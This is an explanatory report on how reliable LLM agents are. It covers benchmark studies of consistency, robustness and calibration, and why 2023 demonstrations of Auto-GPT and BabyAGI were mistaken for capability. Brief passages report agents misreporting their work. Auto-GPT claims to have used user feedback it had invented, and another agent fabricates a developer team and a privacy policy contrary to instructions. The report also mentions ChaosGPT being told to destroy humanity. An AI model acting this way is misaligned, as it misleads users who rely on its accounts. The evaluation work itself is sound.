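The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. It turned off random token sampling where a model allowed it. For those models, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

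The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas open-ended work on the web gives an agent more ways to fail.

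The design of the overall score explains part of its slow rise. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so newer models had little room to improve on those. Consistency can also fall as a model gets better, for example when it goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time. The slow rise means that a user who knows an agent's average success rate still can't tell much about how it will behave on a given attempt, but newer agents may be much more useful than those of 2024.

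### The same task under the same conditions

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results as

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. (An early preprint stated this calculation wrongly, so scores quoted from it may not match.) An agent that fails everything gets full marks, which is deliberate, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy.

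Using only five runs per task also makes low scores on this measure slightly too high. An agent with even odds of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because chance alone will sometimes give it four or five matching results.

All 15 models had low or modest consistency, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem, although consistent failure by the smaller models could produce the same pattern. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order.

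Whether such variation does any harm depends on what varies. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so every difference came from the model. He compared the tool sequences of two runs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. For example, if one run looks up Helen Marsh, reads her calendar and books the meeting, and another skips the calendar, the sequences differ by one deletion. Dividing this by the three calls in the longer sequence gives a similarity of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

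The average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments (the details the model fills in, such as dates and search terms). The final messages to the user were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time. Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task at the median similarity of their tool sequences. In the more similar half, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the less similar half. Variation in the arguments had no significant relationship with correctness, presumably because searches for "Alice" and "alice" usually find the same contact.

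Yagubyan proposes the stability of tool sequences as a measure of reliability that needs no answer key. The large gap between the two groups makes this measure look more useful than it would be. Its correlation with correctness was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Part of the test for correctness was whether the agent called every necessary tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one scored lower on both stability and correctness. Vague tasks also made agents less consistent and may have independently caused errors. An agent that made the same mistake every time would be rated perfectly reliable.

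He also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and he recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so most divergences could hardly have begun much later. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025.

Desktop tasks require far more actions, and the results vary more. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task, using a scaffold called Agent S3. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it succeeded on about 42% of them in some attempts but not others.

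An obvious possible cause of inconsistency between runs is randomness in how a model picks its tokens. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small open models and kept server load from affecting the output. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. Making the agent reuse one written plan in every run did not consistently help either. Even without randomness in the model, each agent solved more tasks in an average run than it solved consistently across all three, since small differences on the screen can lead it to act differently.

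This sensitivity was tested in larger models by making cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's, which started lowest at 35.7%, hardly changed.

### Broken tools and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task reduced agents' success more than technical faults did. Most models kept nearly all of their normal success when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but some lost a good deal when only the wording of the task changed.

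The experimenters simulated faults in 20% of tool calls. Timeouts were the most common fault, followed by server errors, messages that the agent had made too many requests, and refused connections. The published pseudocode suggests that the test was easier than this rate implies, because the program around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error. An error would then reach the agent in about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, the agent would see no error about four times in five. The high scores show that agents coped with occasional errors, but they are little evidence of what agents would do if a service stayed down.

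Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, missing capitals, asides and minor typing errors. Most leading models did almost as well as before on τ-bench, but several succeeded much less often on GAIA. The researchers explain that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading rarely changes what it does. An agent that misreads a research question may begin with a different web search and get further from the answer with every step.

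Some of the loss may come from the test, because GPT-4o could have changed the meaning of an instruction while rewording it. The study describes no safeguard against this beyond telling GPT-4o to preserve all the information. But every model received rewordings generated in the same way, and some handled them much better than others.

Vague instructions also make the same agent less consistent. Yagubyan found that the similarity of arguments fell from 0.72 on clear tasks to 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as a request to help prepare for tomorrow's meetings. Vagueness had a larger effect than the choice of model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld instructions to spell out what the success test required, without adding details that would make the task trivial. In a separate experiment, they let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. In one version the agent learned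 only that it had failed, and in the other a simulated user also explained what was missing. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries after "failed" | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

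A clearer instruction helped GPT-5 and Claude slightly more than up to five retries did. For Kimi, the retries helped more, and the explanations made a very large difference. Much of the apparent unreliability on this benchmark therefore comes from ambiguous instructions. The agent interprets them differently from run to run, and only one interpretation passes the test.

These gains are probably close to the most that clarification can achieve, because the rewritten instructions and the explanations both drew on the benchmark's success test, whereas a real user may not notice a failure or know why it happened. Even with clarified instructions, GPT-5 remained somewhat unreliable. It succeeded in 68.1% of single runs but solved only 57.6% of the tasks in all three runs.

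### Whether agents know when they have failed

An unreliable agent is more useful if it can tell its successful runs from its failed ones. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two skills. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which results to check.

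Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, all the agents were still badly overconfident, although the newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, where it had been low to begin with, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Accepting only the most confident results on τ-bench would have raised the success rate by almost nothing with most models, and modestly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

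More elaborate methods, such as having a second model judge the run, might do better. Rabanser and colleagues used the agent's own rating because companies do not reveal the internal probabilities of their leading models, and because a separate judge adds cost and delay.

Failures also differ in how much damage they do. The most recent models broke the airline desk's rules less often than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. GPT-4o judged the violations from the transcripts, so the counts depend on how an older model interpreted the rules.

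### Whether more capable agents will simply be reliable

Rabanser and colleagues describe their study as a starting point. It covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold could give different results. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures or weights. Turning off randomness may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings. Consistency isn't always desirable either, since someone who asks an agent for new ideas doesn't want the same list every time.

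A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate study, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can report full confidence every time and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect agents but say it doesn't yet matter in practice, because agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can differ in important ways. When an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developers can fix the cause or keep it away from those tasks, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

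Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs. If runs are independent, pass^8 for a given average is lowest when the agent is equally likely to solve every task and highest when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
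| 80% | 16.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 90% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 99% |

At an average success rate of 99%, the objection is largely right about consistency, because even the most erratic agent would succeed in all eight runs on more than nine tasks in ten. The best models score about 90% on τ²-bench, and an agent with that average could succeed in all eight runs on anywhere from 43% to 90% of the tasks. This range covers only repeated runs under identical conditions, so an agent that scores 99% on a benchmark's own wording could still fail when a customer abbreviates a date.

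Reliability matters more when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it. When a customer-service agent issues a refund, the refund is usually final. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a clerk who checks its work without being good enough to replace the clerk.

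## Why plugins and agent frameworks were taken as evidence of capability

Plugins and agent frameworks reached the public before anyone had measured how well they worked. OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023 and Auto-GPT appeared a week later, but Yang and colleagues did not publish their benchmark of Auto-GPT until June. In the meantime, people judged the new systems by announcements, videos and their own experiments. Many concluded that language models could already work on their own or would soon be able to.

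### The argument as people made it in 2023

OpenAI presented plugins as a remedy for the limits of language models, which learn only from training data that may be out of date. It said plugins could be a model's "eyes and ears", an analogy it called imperfect, and supply information too recent, too personal or too specific to be in that data. They could also let the model take limited actions for a user. OpenAI suggested that answers based on retrieved sources might contain fewer invented facts, but warned that tools could make a model's mistakes more harmful. It cited its own working paper, which predicted that models with tools would have much greater economic effects than models without them. On the day of the launch, Willison wrote that plugins made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general-purpose tool.

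In the same week, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a long collection of experiments with GPT-4, some of which involved tools. In one, GPT-4 checked a user's calendar, emailed two other people and booked a dinner. Bubeck and colleagues were impressed that it could do this with little instruction and no worked examples. They also noted that the prompt had to tell GPT-4 it could use tools, and that GPT-4 did not always distinguish tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't, as when it searched the web for the capital of France.

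The boldest version came in April, in Seth Herd's forum post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. Herd thought that programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI would very likely "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM", because the loop adds abilities he considers central to human thought, such as planning, reflection and memory of earlier steps. He was also struck by how easy this was, since BabyAGI had taken about three days to make and GPT-4 had written the code. He expected an internet full of such bots within a year. He described the existing programs as limited and error-prone, and his claims as a prediction of near-future progress.

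Press reports made similar points. Kahn quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who called agents built on GPT models "potentially much more powerful" than the models alone. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* described agents as an important step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work without human involvement.

The reasoning depends on four premises, although few people stated all of them:

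1. A loop turns a model that predicts text into a system that acts on a goal.
2. Tools remove the model's main weaknesses.
3. A demonstration shows what the system can do.
4. Scaffolds improve quickly and cheaply, so present failures will not last.

If all four are true, a video of Auto-GPT completing a task shows a system that pursues goals and has few serious weaknesses, which will soon disappear.

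### Whether a loop makes a model pursue a goal

The first premise is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that a program can work autonomously towards goals written in ordinary language by repeatedly calling a language model for different cognitive tasks. This is partly true, because without a scaffold a model's plan to book a meeting remains text. But the loop only guarantees that the program will call the model again. Whether the next action serves the goal depends on how the model uses the results of the last one.

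In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, Avram Piltch describes asking BabyAGI for five tutorials about Windows 11. It drew up a list and wrote the first tutorial, but then kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier, until Piltch stopped it. BabyAGI's prompts restated the objective on every pass, but the agent did not choose its actions based on their outcomes, and it kept setting new tasks as though it had not finished any tutorials.

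Sully Omar, a developer, told Fast Company Middle East that an agent he built to do market research on waterproof shoes got stuck on shoelaces. He said such agents could not recognise that they had already done something and were going round in a loop.

Auto-GPT also treated feedback it had made up as real. While writing a tutorial for Piltch, it generated a plan to test the text on a sample group of users, and he approved it. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although the text had barely changed. An agent can use a loop to correct itself only if the loop includes information from outside the model, and here the model wrote both the plan and the supposed feedback.

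A comment under Herd's post suggests why people had expected more. The commenter had spent several days with both programs and was surprised by how hard it was to get useful work from them. Even when asked only to write blog posts from a list, they drifted off topic in a way GPT-4 did not in conversation. The commenter concluded that much of the success of ordinary chats had come from the user's constant hints and corrections.

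A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model takes a suitable next step 80% of the time, and a user watching it corrects nine out of ten mistakes. Each step then goes right 98% of the time, and a ten-step job has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finishing without an uncorrected mistake. Without the user, and if the model never notices its own mistakes, the chance is 11% (0.8¹⁰). Anyone who judged the model from supervised conversations would greatly overestimate how well it would work alone.

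Piltch thought the agents' biggest problem was that they never asked the user for more details. One of his readers objected that Auto-GPT let users type comments instead of just approving each step. The correction is fair, but a user who types comments is supplying the supervision that the program was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much tools added

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues tested the second premise directly in November 2023 with *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions that are simple for people to understand but take several steps to answer. An easy one asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website. A harder one shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. Each question has one short answer, which a program can check. The question writers tried to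 ensure that the answer did not appear in plain text on the internet, so that neither memory nor a single search would usually be enough. GAIA uses the real web, so it is not a simulated environment, but it tests the same combination of a model and tools.

The questions have three levels of difficulty, based on how people solved them. Level 1 questions generally take at most five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools.

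At the time, no program could use ChatGPT's plugins automatically, so the researchers typed in the questions by hand. For each question, they picked the tools they thought most useful, either a mode in which GPT-4 could run code and read files or up to three outside plugins, often a link reader, a web browser and a calculation tool. Auto-GPT had to choose its own tools. The overall figures below are averages weighted by the number of questions at each level.

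| System | Level 1 (146) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All questions | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7% | 0.2 |
| Auto-GPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% | 0.2 |
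| Person checking one page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7.4 |

Plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score, so OpenAI was right that tools could make up for some of what the model lacked. When asked where certain specimens from Vietnam ended up, GPT-4 without tools replied that it could not browse the internet. With a browser, it ran one search and correctly answered Saint Petersburg. But GPT-4 with plugins still failed 85% of the questions, including all of the hardest ones. Lack of access to information was therefore only one of several weaknesses, and probably not the main one on these questions.

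Even the 15% overstates what the system could do alone because people had chosen the tools, which is why Mialon and colleagues call it an "oracle" estimate. They also could not reproduce it exactly because plugins kept changing or disappearing from OpenAI's store.

Auto-GPT, which made these choices itself, answered only two or three more questions overall than GPT-4 without any tools. It led at Level 1, by 14.4% to 9.1%, although the paper's text calls its results disappointing even there compared with GPT-4 without plugins. It fell behind at Level 2, where it answered about one question in 245. It was also slower than people at both levels. The paper suggests that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings may be the cause. One of the paper's contributors worked for AutoGPT, which makes it less likely that the researchers simply set the program up badly.

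The human score is slightly inflated because it comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and the researchers repaired or removed questions on which the annotators' answers conflicted for reasons other than a mistake. The 92% therefore describes performance on questions where careful people agree. Correcting for this would hardly narrow the gap of 77 percentage points.

A model with the right information may still use it badly. When Piltch asked Auto-GPT how to customise the Windows 11 Start menu, it found a relevant magazine article, but the tutorial it wrote misstated the Start button's default position and confused the menu with Start11, a separate program.

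Two years later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, analysed transcripts from two scientific benchmarks and found that agents still made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they completed the task. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times more likely to succeed. This may be partly because mistakes are easier to correct in easy tasks, but the result still suggests that the ability to recover matters more than making every tool call correctly.

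### What a demonstration can show

By mid-April 2023, according to Kahn, people had posted videos of BabyAGI running a sales-prospecting operation. Others had used Auto-GPT to research products and prepare for podcasts, and several had used such programs to write and debug software. Auto-GPT's makers encouraged people to treat it as a demonstration, describing it as an experimental application "showcasing the capabilities of the GPT-4 language model" (reproduced in the forum post *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*).

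One genuine success proves that a system can do something but gives almost no information about how often it will. Suppose an agent succeeds at an impressive task 2% of the time and 200 people try it once each. The chance that at least one of them gets a success to post is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A video of that success reflects pass@200, the chance of at least one success in 200 runs, but a viewer who expects the same result is treating it as the success rate of a single run.

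Many demonstrations also had no test for success. A recording of an agent looking for customers shows it searching and writing, but not whether anyone bought anything. Piltch complained that the uses he saw promoted on Twitter were either beyond the program's abilities or too vague to be useful, such as a business plan for an imaginary company.

In his own best session, Piltch asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an invented web design firm. It worked for about 45 minutes through dozens of steps and produced the three files, which would look like a success in a short video. But the privacy policy said the firm might collect several kinds of personal information, although Piltch had specified that it did not collect or sell user data. The home page also praised a team of experienced developers that the agent had made up. A test that only counted the files would have passed this run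 despite both errors.

Some demonstrations were much stronger. Another comment under Herd's post describes a paper in which researchers connected GPT-4 to internet search, a Python interpreter and a robotic chemistry laboratory, and it synthesised chemicals when told to. The commenter was no longer sure that one could deny such systems were artificial general intelligence. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could carry out a multi-step technical procedure. But the researchers had selected the tools for that task, so the result is weak evidence of what the model would do with an arbitrary goal and a general set of tools.

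The lack of reported successes was also evidence. In mid-April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished almost nothing. He found some reports that it was useful for market research, but most of the positive reports described things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could do without it. He also noticed that few people were boasting about results. Auto-GPT was then the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and with that many users, even a 2% success rate on impressive tasks should have produced a steady supply of impressive videos. Mowshowitz allowed that most users don't publicise what they do, and the program was only about two weeks old. Even so, the scarcity of reported successes was better evidence of how often the program succeeded than any single video.

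### How much scaffolds improved agents, and how much models did

Early users knew that the programs often failed, but many thought this hardly mattered. Omar pointed out that agents had existed for only nine days. Mowshowitz expected much better versions in two weeks, even without better models, and thought the agents' tendency to get caught in loops would be "easy enough to fix". The BabyAGI code that Nakajima published was only 105 lines long, so thousands of people could experiment with improvements.

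The failures continued after this period of experimentation. Agents were still getting caught in loops in METR's pilot study later in 2023, and the best agent still failed most of OSWorld's tasks in 2024.

A later comment under Herd's post, apparently by Herd, says that progress had been a bit slower than he expected and gives two main reasons. Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, because people seldom write out all their reasoning and so the training data contained few examples. Improving this took specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1. Agents also had trouble reading web pages as code until models could view them as images. Both problems were in the models, so better agent loops would not have been enough to fix them, and they went away when developers built better models.

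To separate the effects of the scaffold and the model properly, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. The early results from the simulated household show that both mattered. Auto-GPT did far better there with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but the older PaLM did even better with ReAct's worked examples.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), from the same Princeton group as the leaderboard, questions how much elaborate scaffolds add. On a set of short Python problems, it compared much simpler methods with scaffolds that make a model reflect on its code, debug it or search through alternatives. One simple method called the model again whenever its program failed the example tests in the problem. The simple methods were about as accurate, and one of the elaborate scaffolds cost more than fifty times as much. Some of the apparent benefit of reflection may therefore have come from extra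 attempts. The result applies to short problems that come with tests, where retrying is unusually effective.

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, they compared scaffolds designed for the benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold running the same models. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software. If the scaffolds were equally good, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time, and at least 11 only 0.3% of the time. A specialised scaffold therefore probably helps, but Auto-GPT was built on a very different idea, that one loop could be used for any goal.

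On a third benchmark, of tasks on live websites, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also report that one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another $171, though the two differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. They present the ninefold difference in cost as an effect of the scaffold, but the expensive combination used Claude Sonnet 4 and the cheap one used GPT-5, so some of the difference may come from the models and their prices. Most of the leaderboard's results also rest on single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much.

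A scaffold can raise scores for reasons unrelated to ability. One of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench put worked examples in the prompt, and some of these were tasks from the benchmark itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

The clearest recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best available model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the foundation published in September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which favours no company's models, and 99.9% with a scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

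The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher figure is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with the model and OpenAI's context features together. It also shows that a model can do much more than its score with a standard scaffold suggests. Working out what share of the total progress since March came from scaffolds would also require knowing how the March models would have scored with similar help.

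Better context management might have helped early agents very little. Auto-GPT managed context by keeping old text in a database, but GPT-4 still failed almost every Level 2 question in GAIA when using it. A better memory only helps a model that uses it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reread its notes in the vending machine simulation. In the robot arm tests, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score far more than giving Astra a richer display did.

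Scaffolds did improve, and sometimes they made a great difference, but the fourth premise overstates their effect. The failures of 2023 became rarer mainly after developers had trained models to reason and use tools, which was expensive and not something hobbyists could do in three days.

### The opposite inference from Auto-GPT's failures

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. A user had told a copy of Auto-GPT, called ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. Herd found this frightening even though the program was too stupid to get far. One commenter on his post, who had expected ChaosGPT to wander around its objective without making progress, found it reassuring that it did even worse. The commenter took this as some evidence that connecting GPT models together would never produce general intelligence, but conceded that it might work with GPT-5 or a later model.

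This reasoning has two steps. The first is that even a crude scaffold would have revealed the necessary ability if GPT-4 had it, so the failure shows that the model lacked it. The second is that later models of the same kind will fail in the same way.

Another commenter disputed the first step, citing experience running long games of *Dungeons & Dragons* in ChatGPT. With no added program, the model forgot earlier events once the conversation became too long. It did much better when the user had it summarise the conversation and begin again from the summary. The commenter also suggested, among other ideas, having a second copy of the model continually prune the record and keep the important details. Astra's two scores in 2026 support this objection, since the same model did far better when its context was managed differently. But no scaffold of 2023 turned GPT-4 into a dependable agent, so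 the commenter who blamed the model was largely right about GPT-4.

The second step is much weaker, because Auto-GPT was likely to fail whether or not the approach could eventually work. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, a language model in a loop can never become a capable agent, so Auto-GPT is certain to fail. Under the second, the approach works once models are good enough, but Auto-GPT still has a 95% chance of failing because GPT-4 isn't good enough. Seeing Auto-GPT fail should raise that person's probability for the first hypothesis from 50% to only 51%. ChaosGPT is even weaker evidence, since very capable agents would also fail to destroy humanity.

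Sarah Constantin made a more theoretical version of the pessimistic argument, which does not depend on Auto-GPT's results, in an essay that Mowshowitz discusses. She argued that a dangerous agent would need an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that stay the same when its way of representing the world changes. She did not expect AI systems to have these in the 2020s. Mowshowitz replied that a system with a good model of the world would have to understand causes, and that years of work on scaffolds could make goals about as stable as they are in people. Constantin's claim concerns agents that could threaten humanity, so success at booking flights or filing expenses does not refute it.

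Kinniment and colleagues at METR were more careful about what a failure shows, warning that tests such as theirs were not enough to rule out dangerous abilities in agents of the near future. Such a test sets no upper limit on the risk from a model, because other people may later give the model better tools, better prompts or more training. A failure therefore shows only that a system did not do a task with the help it had, while one properly checked success shows that it can. Failures become more informative as more people try hard, in different ways, to make the system succeed.

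By 2026 the pessimistic inference had clearly proved wrong. Agents still consist of a language model that calls tools in a loop, and the best of them now outscore people on OSWorld's short desktop tasks. The optimists were right that agents would improve, but they expected it too soon and gave scaffolds too much of the credit. The videos of 2023 were also poor evidence for their prediction, because they would have looked the same if models had stopped improving that spring.

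Mowshowitz quotes a more demanding test from the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad, who proposed at the time that an agent should be able to make money. Agents can now do this in simulation, and have done so in year-long runs of Andon Labs' vending business.
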